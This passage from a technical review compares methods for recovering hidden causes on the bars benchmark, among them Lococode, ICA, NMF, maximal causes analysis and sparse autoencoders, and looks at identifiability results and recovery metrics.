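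$$B=\sum_{i,j}\log\sum_k\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial w_{ij}}\Big)^2+W\log\sum_k\Bigg(\sum_{i,j}\frac{|\partial y_k/\partial w_{ij}|}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}(\partial y_l/\partial w_{ij})^2}}\Bigg)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is small when the outputs are insensitive to the weights. It pushes hidden units towards zero activity and removes units that the reconstruction can do without. The right-hand part penalises hidden units that influence the same outputs. If the outputs are linear, it depends on the following overlap, summed over all pairs of hidden units $i$ and $u$:

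$$\frac{\sum_k |w_{ki}|\,|w_{ku}|}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_u\rVert},$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of weights from unit $i$ to the outputs.

Suppose two hidden units represent rows 1 and 2 of a bars image. If each unit draws one row, they share no pixels and the overlap is 0. If one unit draws the sum of the rows and the other draws their difference, they can produce the same images, but the overlap is 1 because the absolute values ignore the minus signs. Reconstruction error does not distinguish these two codes, but $B$ favours the one with a unit per row. A unit for a row and a unit for a column share one pixel and have an overlap of only 0.2.

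$B$ has no term for independence, and simple weights don't always give an independent code. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also trained Lococode on eight equally likely input patterns, each with a different one of its eight components high. With values of 0.2 and 0.8 and five hidden units, seven of ten runs kept three on-off units with independent values. With values of 0 and 1 and eight hidden units, almost every input got its own unit. The units in that code are not independent, because when one is on, the others are off. The source of the data was the same in both cases, but a different code had a lower penalty.

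### The test and its results

The bars test used a grid of 5 by 5 pixels with 10 possible bars, each present with probability 1/5. Rows and columns could appear in the same image. Peter Dayan and Richard Zemel had found in 1995 that even a version that didn't mix rows and columns was hard for the algorithms they compared. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained their network on 500 random images for 5,000 passes and gave it 25 hidden units, 15 more than it needed.

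Lococode pruned 15 units. Each of the remaining 10 represented one bar and was either on or off, so the code was factorial and matched the true causes. The squared error in training averaged 0.11 over ten runs. Only one test image had an output off by 0.3 or more. The same kind of autoencoder without $B$ pruned nothing and learned unstructured weights, whether it had 25, 15 or 10 hidden units. An autoencoder with spare capacity therefore doesn't find the bars simply by learning to reconstruct them.

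Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ran ICA on 1,000 images using the JADE algorithm, which whitens the data and then looks for a suitable rotation using fourth-order statistics, such as kurtosis. With 10 components, some bars were recognisable in the filters but not separated from one another. With 15 components, ICA found no bars. The PCA components were unstructured, as expected from the ties in variance on the 8 by 8 grid.

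They also trained a separate network on each code to reconstruct the images, and measured its squared error on new images. In a noisy version of the task, the brightness of the bars varied and every pixel received Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05. Lococode again kept exactly 10 units, one per bar. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's shorter paper, *LOCOCODE Performs Nonlinear ICA Without Knowing the Number of Sources*, reports how many bits per pixel the noisy codes use when each component is rounded to one of 10 intervals and coded separately.

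| Code | Error, clean bars | Error, noisy bars | Bits per pixel, noisy bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lococode, 10 units kept | 0.081 | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| ICA, 10 components | 0.084 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| PCA, 10 components | 0.086 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| ICA, 15 components | 0.093 | 0.71 | 1.19 |
| PCA, 15 components | 0.155 | 0.72 | 1.17 |

On clean bars, the three codes with 10 components have almost the same reconstruction error, although one has a unit for each bar and another has no recognisable bars. Reconstruction depends on what information a code holds and depends little on how the code arranges it. If a code multiplies the ten bar signals by any invertible matrix, a decoder can learn to undo the multiplication. Reconstruction error can therefore show that a code has lost a bar, but not that each unit stands for one bar.

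The error can be a misleading measure of how well a code represents the bars. On clean bars, PCA with 15 components has nearly twice the error of PCA with 10, although it contains the same 10 components and five more. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber attribute this increase of 0.069 to overfitting by the decoding network. It is far larger than the difference of 0.003 between Lococode and ICA with 10 components. On noisy bars, the ranking reverses and the codes with 15 components have the lowest errors, but the code with the lowest error doesn't represent the bars. The noise has a total variance of $25\times0.05=1.25$ over the image, so a code with an error of 0.71 must carry information about the noise.

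The codes do differ in bits per pixel, which is calculated by adding up the separate entropies of the components, the quantity that Barlow wanted to make small. Lococode needs about 28% fewer bits than ICA with 10 components, at almost the same reconstruction error. Part of this advantage probably comes from its sigmoid units rather than from better separation. A sigmoid unit stays near zero whenever its bar is absent, which is 80% of the time, whereas a linear component varies with the noise.

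Lococode found the number of bars by itself, but in the noisy task Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the known variance of the noise to calculate the lowest error they expected, and set the tolerable error to twice that. Lococode's penalty also suits images in which a few simple causes determine each pixel. They expected Lococode to do worse on mixed sound recordings, where every source affects every measurement and ICA works well. On photographs of wood cells, where the causes are unknown, ICA and Lococode learned very similar features.

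### Why ICA did not separate the bars

Bars violate two of the conditions for linear ICA. One is linear mixing, which fails wherever two bars cross. An average image on this grid has nine pixels on, and one of them is a crossing. That is a larger share than on Földiák's 8 by 8 grid, where it was one in fifteen.

The other violation is that the bar patterns are linearly dependent, which would remain true even if brightness added up at crossings. As on the larger grid, the rows add up to the same filled image as the columns, so the 10 bar patterns span only 9 of the image's 25 dimensions. As a result, no linear filter can isolate even a single bar. A filter for row 3 would have to give 1 for row 3 and 0 for every other bar. Its responses would then add up to 1 over the rows and 0 over the columns, which is impossible because both sums must equal its response to the filled image.

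A linear filter can come close, however. One such filter gives each pixel in row 3 a weight of 0.18 and every other pixel a weight of −0.02. Its response is 0.9 to row 3 alone, −0.1 to any other row and 0.1 to any column. If an image contains row 3, the total is at least 0.5, even with crossings. If it doesn't, the total is at most 0.4, unless all five columns are present and fill the image. A threshold of 0.45 therefore correctly separates images with row 3 from those without it, except when the image is completely filled and its pixels don't show whether row 3 is present. The two violations rule out a perfect linear solution, but they don't explain why the filters that ICA found were so far from this one.

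The choice of algorithm and bar probability probably had a lot to do with it. For a signal that is on with probability $p$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)},$$

which is 3.1 at Földiák's value of 1/8 but only 0.25 at 1/5. It reaches zero at about 0.211. By the fourth-order measure that JADE relies on, these bars therefore look almost Gaussian. With 1,000 images, chance variation in how often a bar appears typically shifts the estimate by 0.3, which is more than its true value. The bars are still far from Gaussian in other ways. Their skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is 1.5 where a Gaussian has 0, so an ICA algorithm that uses skewness might have done better. The experiment is good evidence against JADE on these images, but weaker evidence against linear ICA in general.

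The result with 15 components also has a likely explanation. The usual way to get $n$ components is to keep the $n$ directions with the most variance and rescale them to equal variance. For this grid, the same covariance calculation gives nine directions with a variance of at least 0.54, and 16 that arise only from crossings and have a variance of 0.026. Keeping 10 components therefore includes one of these small directions, and keeping 15 includes six. Rescaling amplifies each of them at least 4.6 times relative to the directions that carry the bars.

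Networks with nonlinear units have an advantage here because a threshold can correct a linear filter's errors. Butko and Triesch, in *Exploring the Role of Intrinsic Plasticity for the Learning of Sensory Representations*, call the bars a "standard non-linear ICA problem". They trained 20 competing sigmoid units on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 bars, each present 10% of the time. When they set the units' target activity to the same 10%, the network learned every bar in 19 of 20 trials. A target of 5% produced duplicate filters, and a target of 20% produced single filters that represented several bars. Like Földiák's network, this one therefore depended on the experimenter knowing in advance how often each bar appears.

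### Independence without linear mixing

It is tempting to drop the linear model altogether and look for any transformation, however curved, that makes the outputs independent. But the guarantee of ICA then disappears. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two continuous measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$z = P(x_2' < x_2 \mid x_1),$$

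where $x_2'$ is a fresh draw of the second measurement given the same value of the first. If $x_1$ is a person's height and $x_2$ their weight, $z$ is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and $z$ together also preserve all the information in the data, so they form a factorial code. But weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight form another. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) puts it, this leads to the "absurd case" in which any observed variable could count as an independent component.

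*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; longer version 1999) shows that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because a nonlinear method can make them Gaussian. For example, one can stretch each of two independent continuous sources until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair by 30 degrees and undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have exactly the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a mixture of both sources.

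Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, for methods that try to give each cause its own variable. For any two or more independent sources with a density, infinitely many invertible functions preserve the joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every source. Two models related by such a function produce identical data. A method trained only on the data cannot determine which model is true, so its representation must be mixed up relative to at least one of them.

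The theorem leaves open whether methods might do well in practice because their built-in biases suit real data. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven artificial image sets with known causes, such as the shape and position of an object. They compared six methods, all based on the variational autoencoder, which learns a probabilistic code together with a decoder. They tried six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the causes well, but the experimenters couldn't tell which ones without the true labels. A method's best run on a benchmark can therefore be very different from what a user without labels would get.

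These impossibility results do not cover the bars, because on-off variables have no density and the mixing rule is known. *Binary Independent Component Analysis with OR Mixtures* (Nguyen and Zheng, 2010) proves that independent on-off sources are identifiable, up to their order, when each observation is on if any of its sources is on, which is how bars combine. The proof starts with the simplest patterns and works up. On the 5 by 5 grid, 10.7% of images are blank and 2.7% show only row 3. The second share is 1/4 of the first, which equals $p/(1-p)$ for a source with probability $p = 1/5$. Images that show only row 3 and column 2 make up 0.67%, exactly what two separate bars would produce, so the cross is not a source itself.

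The bars data contain enough information to identify the causes, despite the nonlinear mixing. The proof would not work directly as an algorithm on large images, because even 25 pixels allow over 33 million candidate shapes. The method also needs accurate frequencies, which are hard to estimate from a small sample, since only about 13 of 500 images would show row 3 alone.

When the mixing rule is unknown, identifying the sources requires extra structure, according to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026). Time can provide this structure. If the sources vary smoothly but independently, each must be independent of the others' past values as well as their present ones, which eliminates many false solutions. Another option is an observed auxiliary variable, such as the experimental condition or the person a recording comes from. The sources must be independent within each condition,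 so every additional condition in which their distributions change adds constraints. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports that sufficiently varied conditions determine the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each. *Binary Independent Component Analysis* (2021) applied the same idea to on-off measurements and often recovered the mixing matrix almost perfectly when given exact pairwise probabilities that changed between segments of the data.

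Restricting the mixing function can also help, for instance by assuming it is nearly linear or that each source affects only a few measurements. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) cites a result of this type that needs neither auxiliary variables nor independent sources. Requiring the sources to move the data in perpendicular directions at every point rules out Darmois's construction, but *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* notes that nobody has shown that this gives full identifiability.

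Sparse autoencoders also rely on the mixing being restricted, since their decoder is linear. When there are more features than dimensions, linear filters cannot isolate every feature, just as they cannot isolate the dependent bars. This limit also applies to the linear ICA that *ICA Lens* (2026) uses on language-model activations. A sparse autoencoder can do better because its encoder, like the filter for row 3, applies a threshold after the weighted sum.

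## Comparisons of many algorithms on overlapping bars, 2006 and 2008

By 2006 about fifteen papers had tested learning methods on bars, but they used different grids and different criteria for success. Spratling trained ten algorithms on the same images and scored them all by one rule. *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction* (Lücke and Sahani, 2008) repeated one of those tests with a new method and tabulated older results on the 5 by 5 grid. Together the two papers are the closest thing to a systematic benchmark for the bars problem.

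### Non-negative factors and blocked inputs

Spratling mainly wanted to test non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which looks for two matrices without negative entries such that

$$X \approx AY.$$

Each column of $X$ is an image, each column of $A$ is a pattern of pixels, and $Y$ holds the strength of each pattern in each image. This is the dictionary model with no negative entries in $A$ or $Y$. The rationale is that objects add to an image and never subtract from it, so patterns that cannot cancel one another should correspond to real parts. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung had applied NMF to photographs of faces in 1999 and obtained small, localised patterns. Spratling objected that researchers had judged such patterns only by eye.

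Eight of the ten algorithms were versions of NMF. Two of these had no further constraint and differed in how they measured reconstruction error. One discouraged overlap between patterns. The other five favoured sparse activations, sparse patterns or both. One of these five, non-negative sparse coding, is the most similar of the ten to a sparse autoencoder, because it reconstructs the data as a sum, allows no negative activations and penalises activity.

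The last two algorithms were versions of a neural network that Spratling had developed with Mark Johnson. Its units compete by blocking one another's inputs, which is called dendritic inhibition after the branches on which a nerve cell receives signals. Unit $j$ computes

$$y_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,x'_{ij},\qquad x'_{ij}=x_i\left(1-\alpha\max_{r\neq j}\frac{w_{ri}}{\max_q w_{rq}}\cdot\frac{y_r}{\max_q y_q}\right)^{+}.$$

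Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from pixel $i$ to unit $j$, $x'_{ij}$ is what remains of pixel $i$'s value when it reaches that unit, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The first fraction is large if pixel $i$ matters a lot to unit $r$, and the second is large if unit $r$ is among the most active. The network repeats this calculation while $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 6, so the competition is weak at first.

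Suppose an image contains row 3 and column 2. The unit for row 5 receives one bright pixel, where column 2 crosses row 5. The column 2 unit blocks that pixel, so the row 5 unit becomes inactive. The units for row 3 and column 2 can block only the pixel they share, so both keep seven other pixels and stay active. Unlike Földiák's network, this one needs no target firing rate.

Spratling counted a unit as representing a bar if its weights met two conditions:

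- The weights from the bar's pixels add up to twice the sum for any other row or column.
- The smallest weight from the bar exceeds the mean of all the unit's positive weights.

The score of a run is the number of different bars that at least one unit represents, and the published figures are averages over 25 runs, each with new images. A unit that merges rows 3 and 5 has equal sums for both, so it fails the first condition. A unit that holds only half of row 3 can pass the first condition but fails the second, because some of its weights from that row are zero. The units in Földiák's network would pass both conditions despite their stray weights, with a sum of 8 for the bar and $1+7\times15/64=2.6$ for a column that crosses it.

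### Why NMF learned pieces of bars

On Földiák's 8 by 8 images, with 100 training images and 32 units, most versions of NMF did poorly, but the version with sparse patterns found 15.7 of the 16 bars on average, and the version with both kinds of sparseness found all 16. The dendritic-inhibition network found 15.9, or 14.6 without negative weights. With 400 images, four algorithms found every bar in every run: the same two versions of NMF, non-negative sparse coding, and the dendritic-inhibition network with negative weights.

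The unsuccessful versions often learned the same bar several times or learned bars with pixels missing. Crossings seem to be the main cause. Most versions of NMF improved considerably when Spratling let brightness add up at crossings or showed only parallel bars in each image. A complete row and a complete column predict a brightness of 2 where they cross, but the image has a brightness of only 1 there, so a pattern with a gap can fit better. Spratling, De Meyer and Kompass (2009), in *Unsupervised Learning of Overlapping Image Components Using Divisive Input Modulation*, add that minimising reconstruction error tends to make each unit learn whatever the others have not yet explained, which is often an arbitrary piece of a component.

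This weakens the evidence from faces. If NMF breaks a bar into arbitrary pieces, it may do the same to a face, where even an arbitrary small patch around the mouth can look like a sensible part. The dendritic-inhibition network learned whole, averaged faces from the same kind of photographs. Spratling preferred that result because large parts of the face images recur together, but there is no ground truth to show which result is correct.

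Sparseness constraints helped NMF handle crossings, but a constraint on the patterns forces them all to cover a similar share of the image, and a constraint on the activations forces every pattern to appear in a similar share of the images. Spratling tried a range of settings and found that, on a single task, the results could vary from finding every bar in every run to finding none. The comparison used the settings that gave the best results across all the tasks, but someone with unlabelled data could not choose settings this way.

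The number of units also mattered for non-negative sparse coding, which found every bar with 32 units but was not reliable with 16, the number of bars. The dendritic-inhibition network did equally well with either. This is mildly encouraging for sparse autoencoders, because their users normally choose a wide code without knowing how many features there are. But the extra units can represent things that are not causes, and a score that counts only the bars found does not penalise that.

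### Maximal causes analysis

Lücke and Sahani changed the model of how bars combine. In maximal causes analysis, each hidden cause $s_h$ is on or off, independently of the others, and the expected brightness of pixel $d$ is

$$\max_h\, s_h W_{hd},$$

where $W_{hd}$ is the brightness that cause $h$ alone would give the pixel. The strongest active cause therefore sets the pixel, and the others have no effect on it. For bars of equal brightness this is exactly the rule by which Földiák made the images. The method thus starts with the right account of crossings, whereas NMF has to cope with a wrong one.

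Learning alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. The algorithm first uses its current patterns to work out how probable each combination of causes is for each image. It then resets each pixel of a pattern to the average brightness of that pixel across the images, giving more weight to images in which this cause probably determined it. With ten causes there are 1,024 combinations to consider, and in general the number doubles with each additional cause. Lücke and Sahani therefore tested three approximations:

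- **MCA₃** considers up to three causes at a time and learns how often each one occurs.
- **R-MCA₂** considers up to two, and assumes that all causes are equally frequent and have the same total brightness.
- **R-MCA-NN** is a neural-network version of R-MCA₂ that changes its weights after every image and adds a little random noise to them.

Even with the right model, the search can stop at a poor solution. To make this less likely, the first two algorithms start at a high "temperature", which makes the probabilities of different explanations more equal, and then lower it. The neural network keeps its temperature fixed and relies on its noise to avoid poor solutions.

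### Reliability as a score

Lücke and Sahani scored responses instead of weights. After training, they presented each bar alone and noted which unit responded most strongly. A run succeeds if every bar has a different most active unit. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed, with new images and new random starting weights each time. Their table for the 5 by 5 bars, with the same settings as in the Lococode experiment, includes these results:

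| Method | Reliability without noise | Reliability with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Saund's noisy-or model | 27% | – |
| Dayan and Zemel's competitive model | 69% (parallel bars only) | – |
| Lococode | 96% | – |
| MCA₃ | 81% | 90% |
| R-MCA₂ | 96% | 98% |
| R-MCA-NN | over 99% | over 99% |

The first two are generative models from 1995. In Eric Saund's model, each active cause has its own chance of turning a pixel on, and the pixel stays off only if all of them fail. Dayan and Zemel's model makes the causes compete more strongly for each pixel. Their 69% result is for the easier version of the bars problem, which never mixes rows with columns.

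The other differences in the table are also hard to interpret. Lücke and Sahani took the figures for older methods from the literature, and the 96% for Lococode means one failure in 25 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Lococode also had spare hidden units, while the three new algorithms had exactly ten units for the ten bars. When Lücke and Sahani gave their algorithms 12 units, all three succeeded in all 100 runs. The two spare units therefore improved MCA₃ by more than the gap between it and Lococode.

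Spare units help because MCA₃ usually fails by running short of units. With exactly ten units, two sometimes learn the same bar, which leaves eight units for the other nine bars. One of the eight then learns a faint combination of two bars. Presenting either bar alone activates this unit more strongly than any other, so the run counts as a failure.

Reliability is the share of runs that find every bar, so a run that misses one bar counts the same as a run that finds none. This share can't be worked out from the average number of bars found. On the 8 by 8 grid, NMF with sparse patterns found an average of 15.7 of the 16 bars, which means seven or eight misses over 25 runs. The share of complete runs could be as low as 68% if each miss came from a different run, or as high as 96% if they all came from one run.

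The two scores also measure different things. Spratling and colleagues point out that a unit may hold only some of a component's pixels and still respond reliably whenever the component appears, so it would fail a test of its weights but pass a test of its responses. If several units learn complete copies of the same component, they can pass the test of weights but fail the test of responses, because different units may respond to the component in different images. Spratling and colleagues therefore required a method to do well on both tests. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's decoder vectors may match the true features even if its encoder doesn't activate the right latents.

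### What harder versions exposed

The standard test makes all bars equally common and equally wide. Lücke and Sahani relaxed these conditions in several ways, with twice as many units as bars and 25 runs per test:

| Change to the images | MCA₃ | R-MCA₂ | R-MCA-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three bars, 5 by 5 grid | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Half the bars four times as common as the rest | 88% | 96% | 100% |
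| One wide and two narrow bars in each direction | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-pixel overlapping bars, 9 by 9 grid | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Average of four bars out of 16, 8 by 8 grid | 80% | 76% | 100% |

The algorithms that assume equal frequencies usually did better than MCA₃ even when the frequencies were unequal. Lücke and Sahani suggest that an approximately correct constraint makes the search easier because it leaves fewer parameters to get wrong. But when the common bars appeared in 34% of images and the rare ones in 6%, the reliability of the neural network fell to 92%.

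Spratling introduced a test with bars two pixels wide, in which neighbouring parallel bars share half their pixels. This makes overlap much more important than on the standard grid. Spratling had to lower the first scoring threshold from 2 to 1.5, because weights that match one bar perfectly also cover half of its neighbour, so their sum over the matched bar is only twice their sum over the neighbour. Most versions of NMF failed on these images, but non-negative sparse coding and the two versions with sparse patterns succeeded.

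The dendritic-inhibition network found all 16 bars in most runs with negative weights, but did worse without them. When the network already has units for columns 1–2 and columns 3–4, the bar on columns 2–3 makes both respond at half strength, as they would to two partly hidden bars. If this keeps happening, each unit develops negative weights from the half of the bar that it doesn't represent. These weights suppress both units and let an unused one learn the middle bar.

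Lücke and Sahani ran MCA₃ and R-MCA₂ with the same settings as this test, and both found every bar in every run. Of Spratling's ten algorithms, only non-negative sparse coding had done as well. The results are not entirely comparable, because Lücke and Sahani describe only a response-based scoring rule for their own runs.

Spratling's hardest test varied both the size and the frequency of the bars. On a 16 by 16 grid, each direction had seven bars one pixel wide and one bar nine pixels wide. Horizontal bars appeared with probability 1/8 and vertical bars with probability 1/32, so a given vertical bar appeared in only 12 or 13 of the 400 training images on average. The dendritic-inhibition network found all the bars in 18 of 25 runs. Non-negative sparse coding did so once, and no other version of NMF ever did. A method can do perfectly on the standard bars and fail almost every time when the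 causes differ more in size and frequency. This matters for language models, where some features are surely far rarer than others.

Spare units learn different things under different algorithms. On the 9 by 9 grid, the spare units of MCA₃ learned combinations of bars, while those of the neural network stayed mostly unstructured. At a higher temperature, the network's spare units duplicated bars instead. MCA₃ also estimates how often each cause occurs, and its estimates were much higher for the 16 real bars than for the combinations, so a user could have guessed which units to trust without seeing the true bars. But this worked because the bars were equally common, and a rare cause could be mistaken for an accidental combination.

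### More causes than pixels, and too many bars at once

One of Lücke and Sahani's tests had more causes than dimensions, as in superposition. They used 12 bars on a 3 by 3 grid, with each bar covering two neighbouring pixels and an average of two bars per image. MCA₃ and R-MCA₂ found all 12 in every one of 25 runs. The neural network did too, but only after its temperature had fallen from 16 to about 3.

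Even a method that has found all 12 patterns cannot always identify the bars that produced a single image, because there are 4,096 sets of bars but at most 512 images of nine on-off pixels. For example, two horizontal bars, one above the other, fill the same 2 by 2 square as two vertical bars side by side. The patterns can still be learned from many images, because most of the sets that occur are small.

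When Lücke and Sahani removed blank and single-bar images, MCA₃ with ten units still found every bar in 37 of 100 runs, or 69 of 100 with noise. When they removed every image with fewer than three bars, all three approximations failed to learn single bars. Such images make up 68% of the data on the standard 5 by 5 grid.

The approximations explain much of this failure. MCA₃ changes its patterns only to the extent that one or two causes account for an image, and R-MCA₂ only to the extent that a single cause does. Removing images makes learning harder, but it also breaks the assumption that the bars are independent. If every image must contain at least three of the ten bars, any two given bars appear together in 10.3% of images, compared with 12.2% if the bars were independent.

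A high average number of bars was much less of a problem. In the test with 16 bars and an average of four per image, about 20% of images still had fewer than three bars, and the neural network succeeded every time. These algorithms seem to depend on whether the data include enough simple examples. The average number of active features, which L0 measures, does not show whether they do.

### Methods specialised to the test

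Lücke and Sahani worried that, for most algorithms tested on bars, it was hard to know "how specialized they are to the form of this test". For instance, an algorithm might depend on all bars being equally common or equally wide. The variants were meant to reveal such dependence, and they clearly did so for NMF with sparseness constraints.

But testing more kinds of bars is only a partial answer, because the rule for combining causes in maximal causes analysis fits every one of these variants exactly, and the starting temperatures came from experiments on bars. Lücke and Sahani had to lower those temperatures for other data. They did find some evidence beyond images, in recordings of six speech sounds. In each narrow frequency band, the loudest sound largely determines the loudness of a mixture, because two equally loud sounds together are at most 3 decibels louder than either alone. MCA₃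 separated all six sounds in 21 of 25 runs, and the other two algorithms did so in every run, though the neural network needed a different temperature.

The researchers who ran these comparisons had designed one of the competing methods, and their own usually performed best. Spratling found that the dendritic-inhibition network was the best overall. Lücke and Sahani found that their algorithms were more robust on the two-pixel bars, but conceded that the older network seemed to handle large differences in size better. Spratling's *Unsupervised learning of generative and discriminative weights encoding elementary image components* (2012) again reported state-of-the-art results on several versions of the bars problem, this time with a different algorithm. This pattern suggests that researchers know their own method better than its rivals and are more likely to find settings that suit it, though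 it doesn't mean that the results are wrong.

As a stricter test, Spratling and colleagues replaced the bars with squares on a 6 by 6 grid, in three sizes that overlapped by as much as 75%. In some tests the squares also varied in brightness and frequency, and nearer squares hid those behind them. They chose each algorithm's settings by trial and error and then kept them fixed. NMF with sparse patterns did very well on squares three pixels wide and poorly on squares two or four pixels wide. Other settings worked for the other sizes, but none worked for all three. The dendritic-inhibition network and the paper's new algorithm both handled the whole range, so the network's success on bars was not due only to their shape.

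Methods can miss bars even when brightness adds up where bars cross in the images. In *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs*, Velychko, Fischer and colleagues (2024) trained a probabilistic version of sparse coding on 1,000 such images, each 5 by 5 pixels. The strength of each bar was a random positive or negative number, usually small, and each pixel received a little noise. The learner used the same model that had generated the data, with ten units for the ten bars. It recovered all the bars in 7 of 10 runs. In the failed runs, some units usually contained two bars, much like the merged units of MCA₃.

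These images were not simple in the way MCA₃ requires. With the distribution Velychko and colleagues used, about nine of the ten bars in an average image are stronger than the noise in a single pixel. Differences in strength can evidently help a method separate causes that are almost always present together. On-off bars lack these differences, so a benchmark built from them may be harder in this respect than one with graded features.

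The failed runs also ended with a slightly lower value of the training objective, so a user could have identified them without knowing the true bars. If each run independently has a 70% chance of success, five runs will all fail only about 0.2% of the time, so choosing the run with the best objective value would nearly always give the right answer. This works as long as the objective ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, which isn't guaranteed for plain NMF on the standard bars, where its objective can favour patterns with gaps.

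## Sparse autoencoders on small artificial dictionaries

If brightness adds where bars cross, a bars image is a sum of a few fixed patterns, and a sparse autoencoder models its data the same way. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture tested sparse autoencoders on similar data, with random directions in place of the bars. They used more directions than the data had dimensions, to imitate superposition. They didn't know what to expect, since an autoencoder might reconstruct such data well and still have latents unrelated to the true features, as plain autoencoders had on the 5 by 5 bars.

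### The 2022 experiment

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes data with 256 dimensions and 512 true features, each a random direction of length 1. To make a data point, the team multiplied each of a few features by a random strength between 0 and 1 and added the results.

Some features were more common than others, and their activity was correlated. To generate the data, the team drew a vector from a correlated normal distribution, converted each entry to a percentile, and used the percentiles as the features' probabilities of being active. They then made these probabilities decay exponentially from the first feature to the last. Given the probabilities, each feature switched on independently. These data are less tidy than standard bars, although the team didn't try different strengths of correlation.

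A basic sparse autoencoder with 512 latents, trained with the usual L1 penalty on the sum of the activations, recovered the features almost completely when the penalty's coefficient was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. With a much smaller coefficient, it still reconstructed the data well, but its latents no longer matched the features. With a much larger coefficient, too few latents became active.

The number of latents mattered less. At a coefficient of 0.1, autoencoders with one to eight times as many latents as true features recovered nearly all of the features, and the score fell only slowly as the number of latents grew. Larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, but this may have been only because the penalty was divided by the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on the same activity. Sharkey later regretted that choice. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse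 Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the main result and mentions two further replications.

The team then moved to a six-layer language model of width 256 that they had trained on Wikipedia. Since they could no longer score recovery, they relied on three signs that had pointed to good settings on the artificial data: the number of dead latents (those that never activate), a plateau in the losses, and agreement with larger dictionaries. None of these clearly indicated good settings for the language model. For example, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents in the layer the team examined most closely.

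The Conjecture team took this as very weak evidence that the model represented over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. Other explanations were noise, features without a single fixed direction, and far more superposition than two features per dimension. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* had more success with models of width 32, finding many more latents than dimensions that closely matched latents in larger dictionaries. But the artificial test had not shown which settings to use on a language model or how to recognise them.

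### Two scores for recovery

The Conjecture team measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For true features $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and learned decoder vectors $d_1,\dots,d_m$,

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_j \cos(f_i,d_j).$$

Each true feature takes its best match, even if another feature has already taken the same vector. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) forbids this. In terms of cosines it is

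$$\text{MCC}=\frac1n\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^n|\cos(f_i,d_{\pi(i)})|,$$

where $\pi$ assigns a different learned vector to each feature.

Suppose there are three perpendicular features, and two latents have learned $f_1$ while the third points midway between $f_2$ and $f_3$. When maximal causes analysis failed on the bars, it usually failed in this way. The features' best matches have cosines of 1, 0.71 and 0.71, so the MMCS is 0.80. Under one-to-one matching, only one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ can be matched to the merged latent. The other is matched to the second copy of $f_1$, with a cosine of 0, so the MCC is 0.57. The MMCS makes the failure look much milder because it lets $f_2$ and $f_3$ both match the merged latent.

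Neither score penalises extra latents that match no feature. Adding latents to a fixed dictionary can only raise the MMCS or leave it unchanged, so the wide dictionaries' good scores in 2022 don't show what the other latents had learned. Both scores also describe the dictionary, not the activations, unless they are computed separately for the activations. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) computed both, using absolute correlations instead of cosines.

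### What a one-step encoder cannot compute

Even with the right dictionary, a sparse autoencoder can compute the wrong activations, because its encoder computes them in a single pass instead of searching for them as classical sparse coding does. The resulting loss in accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

Suppose, for example, that a dictionary has three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If two features are active with strength 1, dot products give 0.5 for each. Yet every point in the plane has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active features, because it lies between two of the directions or on one of them. A search for that code would find the correct strengths of 1 and 1.

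O'Neill and colleagues proved that no choice of encoder weights can avoid such errors for all sparse inputs. Let there be $N$ features in $M<N$ dimensions, and let $G_{ij}$ be the effect of feature $j$, at strength 1, on latent $i$ before the ReLU. For non-negative features and an encoder without a bias, the argument runs as follows:

1. When feature $j$ appears alone, latent $j$ must report its strength, so $G_{jj}=1$. Every other latent must stay silent, so $G_{ij}\le 0$.
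2. When features $i$ and $j$ appear together, latent $i$ must still report the strength of feature $i$ exactly. Feature $j$ therefore can't push it up or down, and $G_{ij}=0$.
3. If every pair can occur, $G$ must be the identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But the encoder sees the features only through $M$ dimensions, so the rank of $G$ is at most $M$.

The theorem requires only that features appear alone and in pairs, as bars do, and does not assume independence. It also applies to additive bars on the 8 by 8 grid, because the 16 bar patterns span only 15 of the 64 pixel dimensions. But the theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code, and does not give the size of the errors on typical data. For bars these errors may be small, since a filter with a threshold can detect almost perfectly whether a given bar is present.

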